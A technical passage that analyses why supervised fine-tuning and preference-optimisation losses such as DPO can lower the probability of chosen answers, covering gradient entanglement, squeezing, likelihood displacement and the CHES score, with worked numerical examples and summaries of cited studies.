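Hong and colleagues base their simpler explanation, that nothing in the loss holds the rejected answers down, on the cross-entropy form of the SFT loss. At each position it is

$$-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. They argue that, because of those zeros, the loss doesn't directly penalize the logits of the other tokens.

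But the target's probability depends on every logit through the softmax, so each step also lowers the logit of every other token $v$ by $\eta\, s(v)$, which is largest for the most probable alternatives.

The measurements don't support the explanation that bad answers become more likely because the loss doesn't penalize them, either. Ren and Sutherland's shuffled sentences became less likely throughout SFT, although the loss has no term for them. In the Great Wall example, the probability of "yes", where the bad answer splits from the good one, falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The bad answer still becomes more likely overall because the rise in the probability of the shared opening outweighs that drop.

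Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *SRFT*, a study of ways to combine SFT with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They conclude from the gradient that SFT raises the target tokens and lowers all other tokens in the vocabulary. This is true of the logits and of the other tokens' combined probability, but the probability of an individual non-target token can still rise, as the case with a third token at 0.90 shows.

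One of their own results fits this exception. When they used SFT on a Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters, its entropy rose briefly before a long decline. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens, so the rise shows that SFT doesn't always sharpen the model's predictions. It may have happened because the first steps mainly took probability away from tokens that the model strongly preferred. Fu and colleagues also found that SFT changed token probabilities across whole responses, while reinforcement learning changed only a small subset of tokens.

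SFT gives no direct signal in contexts that occur only in the bad answer. Hong and colleagues are right that something is missing, but this gap is narrower than a missing penalty on other tokens. Suppose the bad answer continues "yes, it is the only human structure visible from there". Training on "The answer is no" lowers the probability of "yes", but it doesn't train the model on what should follow "yes". The probabilities of those later tokens change only through the kernel, which may raise or lower them. If random sampling produces a "yes", the model may well finish the sentence much as it would have before fine-tuning.

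SFT also gives the model no information about which alternatives are bad. For example, the training answer to a request for help with a crime might be a refusal that begins with "I". If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, and "Sorry" and "Sure" 0.25 each, then the formula for a differing token shows that one step lowers the log-probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure" by the same amount, 0.375 times the learning rate. This happens even though "Sorry" probably begins another refusal and "Sure" probably begins the harmful answer. Only other training examples, such as refusals that begin with "Sorry", can teach the model to treat the two differently.

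## Why preference losses move both answers the same way

An SFT step on the chosen answer also makes the rejected answer more likely whenever the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities have a positive inner product. DPO also trains the model away from the rejected answer. This makes the rejected answer less likely, but when the inner product is positive, it makes the chosen answer less likely too. Each answer's probability therefore depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call "gradient entanglement."

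### One DPO step

Write $g_+$ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_-$ for the gradient of the rejected answer's. Differentiating the DPO loss on one pair gives the gradient descent step

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta = C\,(g_+ - g_-), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The factor $C$ is positive. It starts at $\eta\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence. Taking the inner product of each answer's gradient with this step gives the two changes:

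$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_- \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_+, g_- \rangle - \|g_-\|^2\big)$$

The squared norm $\|g\|^2$ is the inner product of a gradient with itself. It is large if small parameter changes can move the answer's log-probability a lot.

Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. A two-parameter model with gradients of (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.66) has these values. The table leaves out the common factor in front of each step.

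| Training | Step | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answer | (2, 0) | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| DPO | (−0.5, −1.66) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| DPO with the chosen side weighted double | (1.5, −1.66) | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Increasing the first parameter makes both answers more likely, but it affects the rejected one more. DPO adds 2 for the chosen answer and subtracts 2.5 for the rejected one, so the parameter decreases and the chosen answer becomes less likely. SFT trains on the chosen answer, but in this example it makes both answers more likely, the rejected one more so.

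### Three possible outcomes

Subtracting one change from the other gives the change in the margin:

$$\Delta m \approx C\,\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$$

A small DPO step on one pair changes its margin in proportion to the squared norm of the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients, so the margin always widens unless those gradients are identical. The chosen answer therefore can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues list the three remaining outcomes, in which both answers become more likely, both become less likely, or the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

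| Inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Between the two, with the chosen answer's squared norm smaller | Falls | Falls further |
| Between the two, with the rejected answer's squared norm smaller | Rises further | Rises |

An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two norms. The squared norms in the example are 4 and 9, so the limit is 2 × 3 = 6. If the inner product is between 4 and 6, both answers become less likely. If it is below 4, the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely.

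A small DPO step therefore makes the chosen answer less likely only if the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently larger than the chosen answer's, as well as similar to it. If the two gradients have equal norms, their inner product can't exceed either squared norm, so the step can't make the chosen answer less likely or the rejected answer more likely, however similar the gradients are.

Yuan and colleagues found that it often is larger, which fits the many DPO runs where the probabilities of both answers fall. One likely reason is that unlikely tokens have large gradients. In the lookup-table model, a token's squared gradient norm is close to zero when the model gives the token a probability near 1, and about 1 or more when the token is very unlikely. A longer answer also has more tokens contributing to its gradient.

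SFT on the chosen answers before DPO should increase the imbalance, because it makes the model more certain of their tokens and so shrinks their gradients. This may partly explain why Ren and Sutherland saw log-probabilities fall faster under DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one.

Both answers rise if we swap the two norms in the example, so that the chosen answer has 9 and the rejected answer 4. DPO then raises the chosen answer by 4 and the rejected answer by 1. This could happen if the rejected answer is harmful text that the model already writes fluently and the chosen answer is a refusal in an unfamiliar style.

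### Giving the two answers different weights

Most preference losses differ from DPO only in how hard they push on each answer. Their step has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta = \eta\,(d_w\, g_+ - d_l\, g_-)$$

where $d_w$ is the weight on the chosen answer (the winner) and $d_l$ the weight on the rejected answer (the loser). In DPO the two weights are always equal. If both weights and the inner product are positive, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise as long as

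$$\frac{\langle g_+, g_- \rangle}{\|g_+\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_-\|^2}{\langle g_+, g_- \rangle}$$

If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive weights will do.

In the example, the limits are 5/4 = 1.25 and 9/5 = 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, and the doubled weight of 2 is too high. At a ratio of 1.5, the chosen answer gains 1 and the rejected answer loses 1.5. This step is the same length as DPO's, but it widens the margin by 2.5 instead of 3, which is a sixth less.

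*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this range of ratios the disentanglement band. Its width depends on the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. Here the cosine similarity is 5/6, which makes the upper limit 1.44 times the lower one. If it were 0.99, the limits would be only 2% apart, so a workable ratio exists for very similar answers but is hard to hit.

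#### Losses with an imitation term

An imitation term adds a constant $\lambda$ to the chosen answer's weight and leaves the other weight alone. Added to DPO, it gives a ratio of

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)}$$

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the imitation term increasingly dominates the update as the margin grows, because the denominator shrinks but $\lambda$ does not. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.025$, and the gradients of the example stay fixed.

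| Growth of the margin since the start | Ratio of weights | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Chosen answer rises, rejected answer falls |
| 10 | 1.9 | Both rise, the chosen answer more |
| 20 | 3.1 | Both rise, the chosen answer more |
| 30 | 6.3 | Both rise, the rejected answer more |

The rejected answer starts to become more likely once the margin has grown by about 8. When the margin has grown by about 24, the ratio reaches 4, and each step after that narrows the margin. So an imitation term that keeps the good answer from becoming less likely can also make the rejected one more likely again, even if the term's weight worked well at the start.

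In real training, the gradients change. As the chosen answer becomes more likely, its gradient shrinks, which raises both limits of the band. If that gradient's norm halved and the angle between the two gradients stayed the same, the limits would double to 2.5 and 3.6. Whether the ratio rises above the band therefore has to be measured.

Chen and colleagues measured this on models from Pythia-410M to Qwen2.5-7B. On the smallest model, DPO's ratio repeatedly fell below the band, and both answers became less likely. Under CPO, a margin loss with an imitation term, the ratio often drifted to the top of the band or past it, and both answers became more likely. CPO's band was fairly wide, so similar gradients were not the main cause. The DPO pattern was clearer on Pythia-2.8B and milder on Qwen2.5-7B. The drift in the example therefore also occurs in real training, but these observations don't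 separate the effect of the ratio from the other differences between the two losses.

The size of the imitation term is easy to misjudge, because some implementations sum it over the answer's tokens and others average it. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes a family of language models, gives $\beta = 0.1$ and an imitation coefficient of 0.2. With those settings, training would start at a ratio of 5 if the term is summed, but at 1.02 if it is averaged over a 200-token answer, which is almost the same as plain DPO.

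#### Losses that adjust for length, and losses with separate targets

SimPO compares per-token averages, so its ratio of weights is the rejected answer's length divided by the chosen answer's. In the example, a 100-token chosen answer and a 150-token rejected answer would give a ratio of 1.5, which is inside the band. If the lengths were reversed, the ratio would be 0.67, and the chosen answer would fall even further for the same weight on the rejected one.

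Yuan and colleagues conclude that dividing by length helps when one gradient is much larger because the answers differ in length. It can't help when the rejected gradient is larger because the rejected answer's words are less likely. When the answers are equally long, SimPO's ratio is 1, as in DPO, which is consistent with both averages falling in their training curves.

SPPO pulls the chosen answer's log-probability towards a large positive target and the rejected answer's towards an equally large negative one. (Neither is meant to reach its target, and the chosen one can't, because no log-probability exceeds zero.) Each answer's weight is proportional to its distance from its target. With targets of ±1,000 and log-probabilities of −150 for the chosen answer and −200 for the rejected one, the distances are 1,150 and 800, so the chosen answer's weight is 1.44 times the rejected one's. This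 makes it easier for the chosen answer to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the chosen answer's log-probability rose and the rejected one's fell.

But a loss with separate terms for the two answers can still have a ratio outside the band. Chen and colleagues found that the ratio for DDRO, another such loss, stayed visibly outside the band on Pythia-2.8B, and the two answers did not move as intended.

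### Two answers that differ by one word

The norms and inner products of whole answers are sums over tokens, so we can look for the tokens that make both answers move the same way. Yuan and colleagues prove a theorem about two answers that differ only in one middle token, such as "I think Canberra is the capital" (chosen) and "I think Sydney is the capital" (rejected).

**Before the difference.** The words "I think" have the same context in both answers, so their gradients are identical and cancel, leaving their probabilities unchanged. Sasaki and Sato make the same argument about shared tokens, especially those near the start. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, they found that more than 90% of the entries in $g_+ - g_-$ were close to zero, as we would expect from such cancellation.

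**At the difference.** As before, $s(c)$ and $s(r)$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. Each answer's gradient with respect to the logits is 1 at its own token minus the model's probabilities, as in SFT, and these probabilities cancel in the subtraction. DPO therefore raises the chosen token's logit by $C$, lowers the rejected token's by $C$ and leaves all others alone. Subtracting the average logit change, $C\,(s(c) - s(r))$, gives

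$$\Delta \log s(c) \approx C\,\big(1 - s(c) + s(r)\big), \qquad \Delta \log s(r) \approx -C\,\big(1 + s(c) - s(r)\big)$$

The chosen token always gains and the rejected token always loses. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, "Canberra" gains 0.7 and "Sydney" loses 1.3, in units of $C$. (In the main text of Yuan and colleagues' paper, the first formula has the signs of the two probabilities reversed, but the appendix has them right. Both versions are positive, so the chosen token gains either way.)

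**After the difference.** DPO pushes the probability of "is the capital" up after "Canberra" and down after "Sydney". The contexts are similar, so each push affects both answers. Suppose "is" has a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.8 after "Sydney", with one alternative in each case. The squared gradient norms are then 0.02 and 0.08, and the inner product is 0.04 if the contexts overlap completely. As in the 4, 9, 5 example, the inner product is larger than the chosen answer's squared norm, so the word's log-probability falls in both answers. For a small step, it falls by 0.02 times the step size in the chosen answer and 0.04 times the step size in the rejected one.

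These losses add up as the answers share more tokens after the difference. At 0.02 per token, 35 shared tokens would cancel the gain of 0.7 at "Canberra". Far fewer are needed when the model is less certain of them. If each shared token had a probability of 0.6 in the chosen answer and 0.3 in the rejected one, the chosen answer would lose 0.24 per token, and three tokens would be enough.

The drop in the shared words' probability depends on two assumptions. One, which Yuan and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper, is that these words are more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one. This is plausible after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, but if the words were more likely after the rejected token, they would become more likely in both answers.

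The theorem also assumes that each later update applies in full to both answers, as if the contexts after "Canberra" and "Sydney" shared the same logits. In a strict lookup table, where each context has its own logits, the later words of the chosen answer would gain probability. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. If the later words have probability 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.8 in the rejected one, those in the chosen answer lose probability only if more than half of the update to one context carries over to the other.

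Both answers in a pair normally end with the same end-of-answer marker, which always comes after the point where the answers differ. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* describes leaving this marker out of the DPO loss to make training more stable, because the loss pushes shared tokens in both directions.

### Batches and optimisers

The calculations so far cover one pair, one small step and plain gradient descent. In practice each step averages over a batch of pairs, so an answer's probability also depends on the gradients of answers to other prompts.

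*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares one gradient step on a single preference pair with one step on a batch of pairs. The step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It also made an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one noticeably more likely. The step on a batch made many of the chosen answers less likely.

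A chosen answer can therefore become less likely even if its own pair would have raised it. Suppose its own pair contributes +2 and each of the 31 other pairs in the batch contributes −0.1. The total is −1.1, so the answer becomes less likely. A pair's margin is also no longer guaranteed to grow, since a step that lowers the average loss can still narrow the margin of a particular pair. Inner products still determine the changes, but similarity between different pairs may matter as much as similarity within a pair.

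In an appendix to *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the single-pair calculation for individual tokens and find that a token in the chosen answer can lose probability while the pair's margin grows. They add that minibatches and AdamW, the optimiser they trained with, change the actual update. They present the calculation as a way to identify the interaction between tokens, not as a model of the optimiser.

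AdamW scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. *OPUS* (2026), a paper on selecting pretraining data, approximates an AdamW step as the gradient with each entry multiplied by its own positive factor, plus a term from earlier steps. Without that term, the three outcomes still apply, but the norms and inner products weight some parameters more than others.

With AdamW, the three numbers in the example no longer determine the outcome. A new pair of gradients, (1.41, 1.41) and (0.59, 2.94), also has squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, so plain gradient descent again lowers the chosen answer by 1. AdamW's first step moves every parameter by the same distance, apart from weight decay (a small pull towards zero). For the new pair, it raises the first parameter and lowers the second, which leaves the chosen answer unchanged. For the original gradients,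 (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.66), it lowers both parameters, and the chosen answer still falls.

Even for a single pair, the condition does not reliably predict what happens over many steps. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with sentiment labels, some chosen answers became less likely even though the measured gradients met the condition for them to become more likely. The researchers suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose.

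## Where the lost probability goes

When DPO makes both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland argue that the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely. Razin and colleagues use the geometry of the model's internal states to explain where it goes, and show that it can go to answers that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

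### The squeezing effect

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at some position, and training only pushes the third one down. Each logit then moves in the opposite direction from an SFT step on that token, by the same amount. With a step size of one, the third logit falls by 0.95 and the other two rise by their own probabilities, 0.80 and 0.15.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
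|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change in logit | +0.80 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
| Old probability times $e^{\text{change}}$ | 1.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Probability after | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The second token loses two fifths of its probability, although the step didn't target it and its logit rose. This happens because the first token's logit rose much more, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The first token gains 0.10, of which about 0.04 comes from the penalised token and 0.06 from the second. Another step of the same size would leave the second token with about 0.04.

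Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a small step against a token $r$, the log-probability of any other token $v$ changes by

$$\Delta \log s(v) \approx \eta\,\Big[\,s(v) + s(r) - \sum_j s(j)^2\,\Big]$$

which is the SFT formula for a differing token with its sign reversed. In the example the squares add up to 0.665. The second token's probability and the penalised token's add up to only 0.20, so the second token falls.

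Ren and Sutherland prove that when only the final layer trains, a step that penalises one token always makes it less likely and always makes the most likely of the other tokens more likely. Among the remaining tokens, likely ones tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, especially when a few tokens hold most of the probability. This squeeze is also stronger when the penalised token was already unlikely. The small-step formula is consistent with these trends, because concentrated predictions have a larger sum of squares and an unlikely penalised token offsets little of it.

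The next table shows the probabilities after one unit step against each token in turn.

| Penalised token | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.80) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Second (0.15) | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Third (0.05) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Both alternatives gain probability only when the step pushes down the most likely token. This is one reason to expect on-policy data to cause less trouble. A rejected answer sampled from the model consists mostly of likely tokens, so pushing them down frees probability for other tokens. An off-policy answer may contain tokens that the model would almost never write. Pushing those down frees hardly any probability, even though the push on their logits is close to its maximum.

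Ren and Sutherland simulated both cases with 50 possible tokens. When they penalised the most likely token, its lost probability went to three others that were already fairly likely, and the rest barely changed. When they penalised a token with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the most likely token gained a lot and all the others fell sharply, including those three.

### The model's most likely tokens during DPO

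To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland fed each model the chosen answer one token at a time. At every position, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token, whether or not it was the next token in the chosen answer, and added up the results. Over eight epochs of DPO, this total rose by 50, from −113 to −63. By comparison, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose by 40 over eight epochs of SFT.

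The rise in this total shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. The total isn't the log-probability of any actual text. Each top token depends on the chosen answer's earlier words rather than on the previous top token, so the top tokens may not form a sentence. The top token at a given position may also change between measurements.

Comparing the two totals also shows where the chosen answer lost probability. At positions where the chosen answer's token is the most likely one, the same number enters both totals, so the widening gap must come from positions where the model gave some other token a higher probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

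They also tested the prediction about unlikely rejected answers by running SFT on both answers before DPO, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely. With this change, the total probability of the most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and later grew more slowly, and other answers lost probability more slowly. This is good evidence that the starting probability of the rejected answer matters. In his thesis, Ren describes squeezing as the result of badly applied gradient ascent, and notes that his experiments cover only models of up to 3 billion parameters and medium-sized datasets.

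However, squeezing has a problem as an explanation of DPO. When the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel on all other logits. If the second token in the example is chosen and the third is rejected, a unit step adds 1 to the second logit, subtracts 1 from the third and leaves the first unchanged. The probabilities become 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, so the chosen token's probability more than doubles and the most likely token's probability falls.

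Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if each answer is a single token and only the final layer trains, the chosen token never becomes less likely during training on that pair. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain why chosen answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. This is a reasonable reply, because the contexts in long answers differ after the first token where the answers diverge. But Ren and Sutherland leave analyzing how the two pushes interact to future work.

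### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues start from the fall itself. Likelihood displacement occurs when training reduces the preference loss but also reduces the average log-probability of the chosen answers:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, and the two subscripts denote the model after and before training. The definition also applies to a single pair, without the averages.

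Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Suppose DPO lowers the probability of "The capital is Canberra". This does no harm if the probability moves to "It's Canberra", but it makes the model worse if the probability moves to "It's Melbourne". Even a small shift can be catastrophic, because the term refers to how good the answers that gain probability are, not how much they gain.

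When a maths problem has one correct result, almost any displacement is catastrophic because nearly all other answers are wrong. Razin and colleagues regard earlier reports that DPO hurt performance on maths and reasoning as probable examples of this.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Let $W_v$ be token $v$'s row in the final matrix, which Razin and colleagues call the token's unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of $W_v$ and the hidden embedding $h$, so $W_v$ acts as a fixed direction for the token in the space of internal states. Tokens with related meanings tend to have related directions.

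Their analysis treats the hidden embedding of each context as something that training can move freely, along with the final matrix, and assumes infinitely small steps. Real networks are less flexible, because all contexts share the same parameters. For a pair of single-token answers, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, towards the chosen token and away from the rejected one. Theorem 1 states that the chosen token's log-probability has a more negative rate of change the larger this sum is:

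$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle \;+ \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The first term is large if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar directions. The second is large if other likely tokens lie in the direction in which the hidden embedding moves. Theorem 2 covers those other tokens. Apart from a positive common factor, the log-probability of each one changes at the rate

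$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all of them. The tokens that gain most in log-probability are therefore the ones best aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens, however likely they were before. Squeezing, by contrast, favours the tokens that were already likely.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate stands for negation, so "No" is (3, 0), "Never" is (6, 3) and "Yes" is (−3, 0). The hidden embedding is (0.4, −2), which gives "No" a probability of 0.91. The model then trains to prefer "No" to "Never". All changes in the table are rates per unit of step size.

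| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.910 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Logit change from moving the hidden embedding | −9 | −27 | +9 |
| Logit change from moving the final matrix | +4.2 | −4.2 | 0 |
| Resulting change in log-probability | −0.9 | −27.3 | +12.9 |

"Never" is a stronger negation than "No" in this example, so "No" minus "Never" is (−3, −3), which points away from negation. Training moves the hidden embedding in that direction, so "Yes" becomes more likely. The margin between "No" and "Never" still widens, which is the goal of DPO.

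This can happen even when the difference doesn't point away from the chosen token. Razin and colleagues found that a large part of the difference is often perpendicular to the chosen token's direction, and tokens that lie along that part can gain probability regardless of their meaning. In their experiments with single-token answers, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

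### Do single-token pairs behave well?

Yuan and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that DPO works as intended on single-token answers. Their theorem assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including the two in the pair. The gradients of the two log-probabilities then have an inner product of $-\|h\|^2/M$. This inner product is negative, so the chosen token gains probability and the rejected one loses it.

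Yuan and colleagues assume that the hidden embeddings are frozen and only the final layer is trained, whereas Razin and colleagues let the embeddings change too. In the example, freezing the hidden embedding removes the table's second row. The log-probability of "No" then rises by 0.4 per unit of step size instead of falling by 0.9, and that of "Yes" falls by 3.8. Razin and colleagues also prove that the chosen token's probability can't fall when the embedding is frozen. This is the same conclusion as the theorem of Yuan and colleagues, but the proof doesn't require an even spread of probability.

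Fine-tuning normally changes the layers that produce the hidden embeddings, so the version with moving embeddings is more realistic. In that version, failure is possible but not certain. If the rejected token's direction were opposite to that of "No", the same movement would make "No" much more likely. But choosing a rejected word that means the opposite of "No" doesn't guarantee this, because words with opposite meanings can have similar directions.

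### Longer answers and the CHES score

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings at different positions also interact. Write $h^+_k$ for the embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h^-_k$ for its counterpart in the rejected answer. Theorem 3 adds a second influence to the one in Theorem 1. The chosen answer's log-probability has a more negative rate of change the larger this quantity is:

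$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

The first sum compares every position in the chosen answer with every position in the rejected one, and the second compares every position in the chosen answer with every position in that same answer. The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. A coefficient is close to 1 if both positions have the same token and the model spread its probability thinly over many other tokens. It is zero if the model was already certain of either token.

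This is the gradient condition of Yuan and colleagues in more detail. The first sum is the final matrix's contribution to the inner product of the two answers' gradients, and the second is its contribution to the squared norm of the chosen answer's gradient.

Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive in several models and datasets. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

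$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

The score uses the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of each answer. It equals the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no gradients. If the sums were (2, 0) for the chosen answer and (2.5, 1.66) for the rejected one, the score would be 5 − 4 = 1. With the answers swapped, it would be 5 − 9 = −4.

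A high score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability, and experiments on subsets of preference data support this. But the score measures more than similarity. Two identical answers score zero, while a rejected answer scores above zero if its sum points in the same direction as the chosen answer's but is longer. The score also replaces the coefficients with ones, so tokens the model gave a high probability count as much as tokens it gave a low one.

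The score depends heavily on length, too. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score simply by adding more terms. A length-normalised version replaces each sum with an average:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle \bar h^+, \bar h^- \rangle - \|\bar h^+\|^2$$

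Predicting which answers will gain probability is much harder than predicting that the chosen one will lose it. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any other answer's probability. Sharing an opening with the chosen answer generally pushes that probability up, and sharing one with the rejected answer generally pushes it down. They couldn't determine the signs of the remaining terms' coefficients in general, so developers usually can't use the theory to predict whether displacement will be benign. The danger is clearest when both answers in a pair are refusals, because the probability may then move to compliance, as it did in one of their experiments.

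Probability can also move to the chosen answers of other prompts. In the single-token case, if the hidden embeddings of two prompts have a positive inner product, training on the first shifts probability under the second towards the first prompt's chosen token. Razin and colleagues checked three models on one set of prompts and found that all these inner products were positive. Training on one pair can therefore lower the probability of another prompt's chosen token, even if that token appears nowhere in the pair.

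### From one step to a whole run

These results all describe the direction of change at one moment. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) investigated whether the push against rejected answers moves the model towards a stable target over a whole training run. They took the fully trained model's answers and measured, at each of several earlier checkpoints, whether a step on the negative part of the loss would make those answers more likely. The loss gradient is the sum of the gradients of its positive and negative parts, so they could score each part separately, which isn't possible from a plot of log-probabilities.

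In one experiment, Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were trained to forget specific information only by making unwanted answers less likely. At every checkpoint, this training moved the models towards the answers they gave at the end of training, which fits the idea that penalising some outputs implicitly selects others.

In DPO, by contrast, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, and the negative part had no clear effect on the direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the negative part at first moved Pythia-2.8B away from its final answers and only later towards them, while the positive part did the opposite. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that train on the model's own sampled answers, the negative part mostly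 opposed the positive part and never steered the model consistently.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it can be misleading to explain DPO or PPO by extending the one-step squeezing result. This warning seems right, but their results don't refute squeezing. Their score measures movement towards the final answers, whereas squeezing concerns the tokens most likely at the time of the step, and the two can differ for much of a run. The rise from −113 to −63 also still needs an explanation, although it reflects both parts of the loss, so we can't tell from it how much the negative part contributed.

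### Why DPO's penalty leaves room for displacement

A further line of theory ignores the steps and looks at where training would end if it reached an optimum. In the objective behind DPO, the standard penalty for drift from the reference model is the KL divergence, which belongs to a family of the form

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

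with $f(t) = t \log t$. The ratio $t$ is 1 when an answer is exactly as likely as it was in the reference model.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, typically two per prompt. Changes in the probabilities of all other answers then don't affect the penalty. For each answer in the dataset, the KL term is lowest when the answer's probability is $1/e$, or about 0.37, times its probability under the reference model, so making the answer less likely reduces the penalty down to that point.

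Suppose some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as that of either dataset answer, which is plausible because there are so many possible answers. Every optimal solution to the restricted problem then gives each dataset answer at most 37% of its reference probability. In the Australian example, the Canberra sentence would fall from 0.108 to 0.040 or less and the Sydney sentence from 0.054 to 0.020 or less. At least 0.10 of probability would move to other answers.

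The function $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above to avoid this ceiling. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They prove that the condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient, and their theory covers optimal solutions rather than the path that training takes. DPO's loss is also compatible with the original problem, where the penalty covers every answer, so the loss permits an outcome under this ceiling, but a given run won't necessarily end there.

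One function that meets the condition is $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct with it on pairs of summaries still made chosen answers less likely, but by less than DPO did, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The two methods differed even more in whether the falls continued. Among chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with only 4.21% under the new function.

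## Experiments that vary how alike the two answers are

According to the theory, DPO is most likely to lower the probability of the chosen answer when the rejected answer resembles it. Yuan et al. and Razin et al. tested this by training models on pairs of answers that were more or less alike. The prediction held for some kinds of resemblance, but in ordinary preference data, shared wording was a poor predictor of whether the probability would fall.

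### Adding shared words to a one-word answer

Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!" The chosen answer gave the true label and the rejected answer gave the opposite one. The researchers made four versions of the dataset that differ only in the words around the label.

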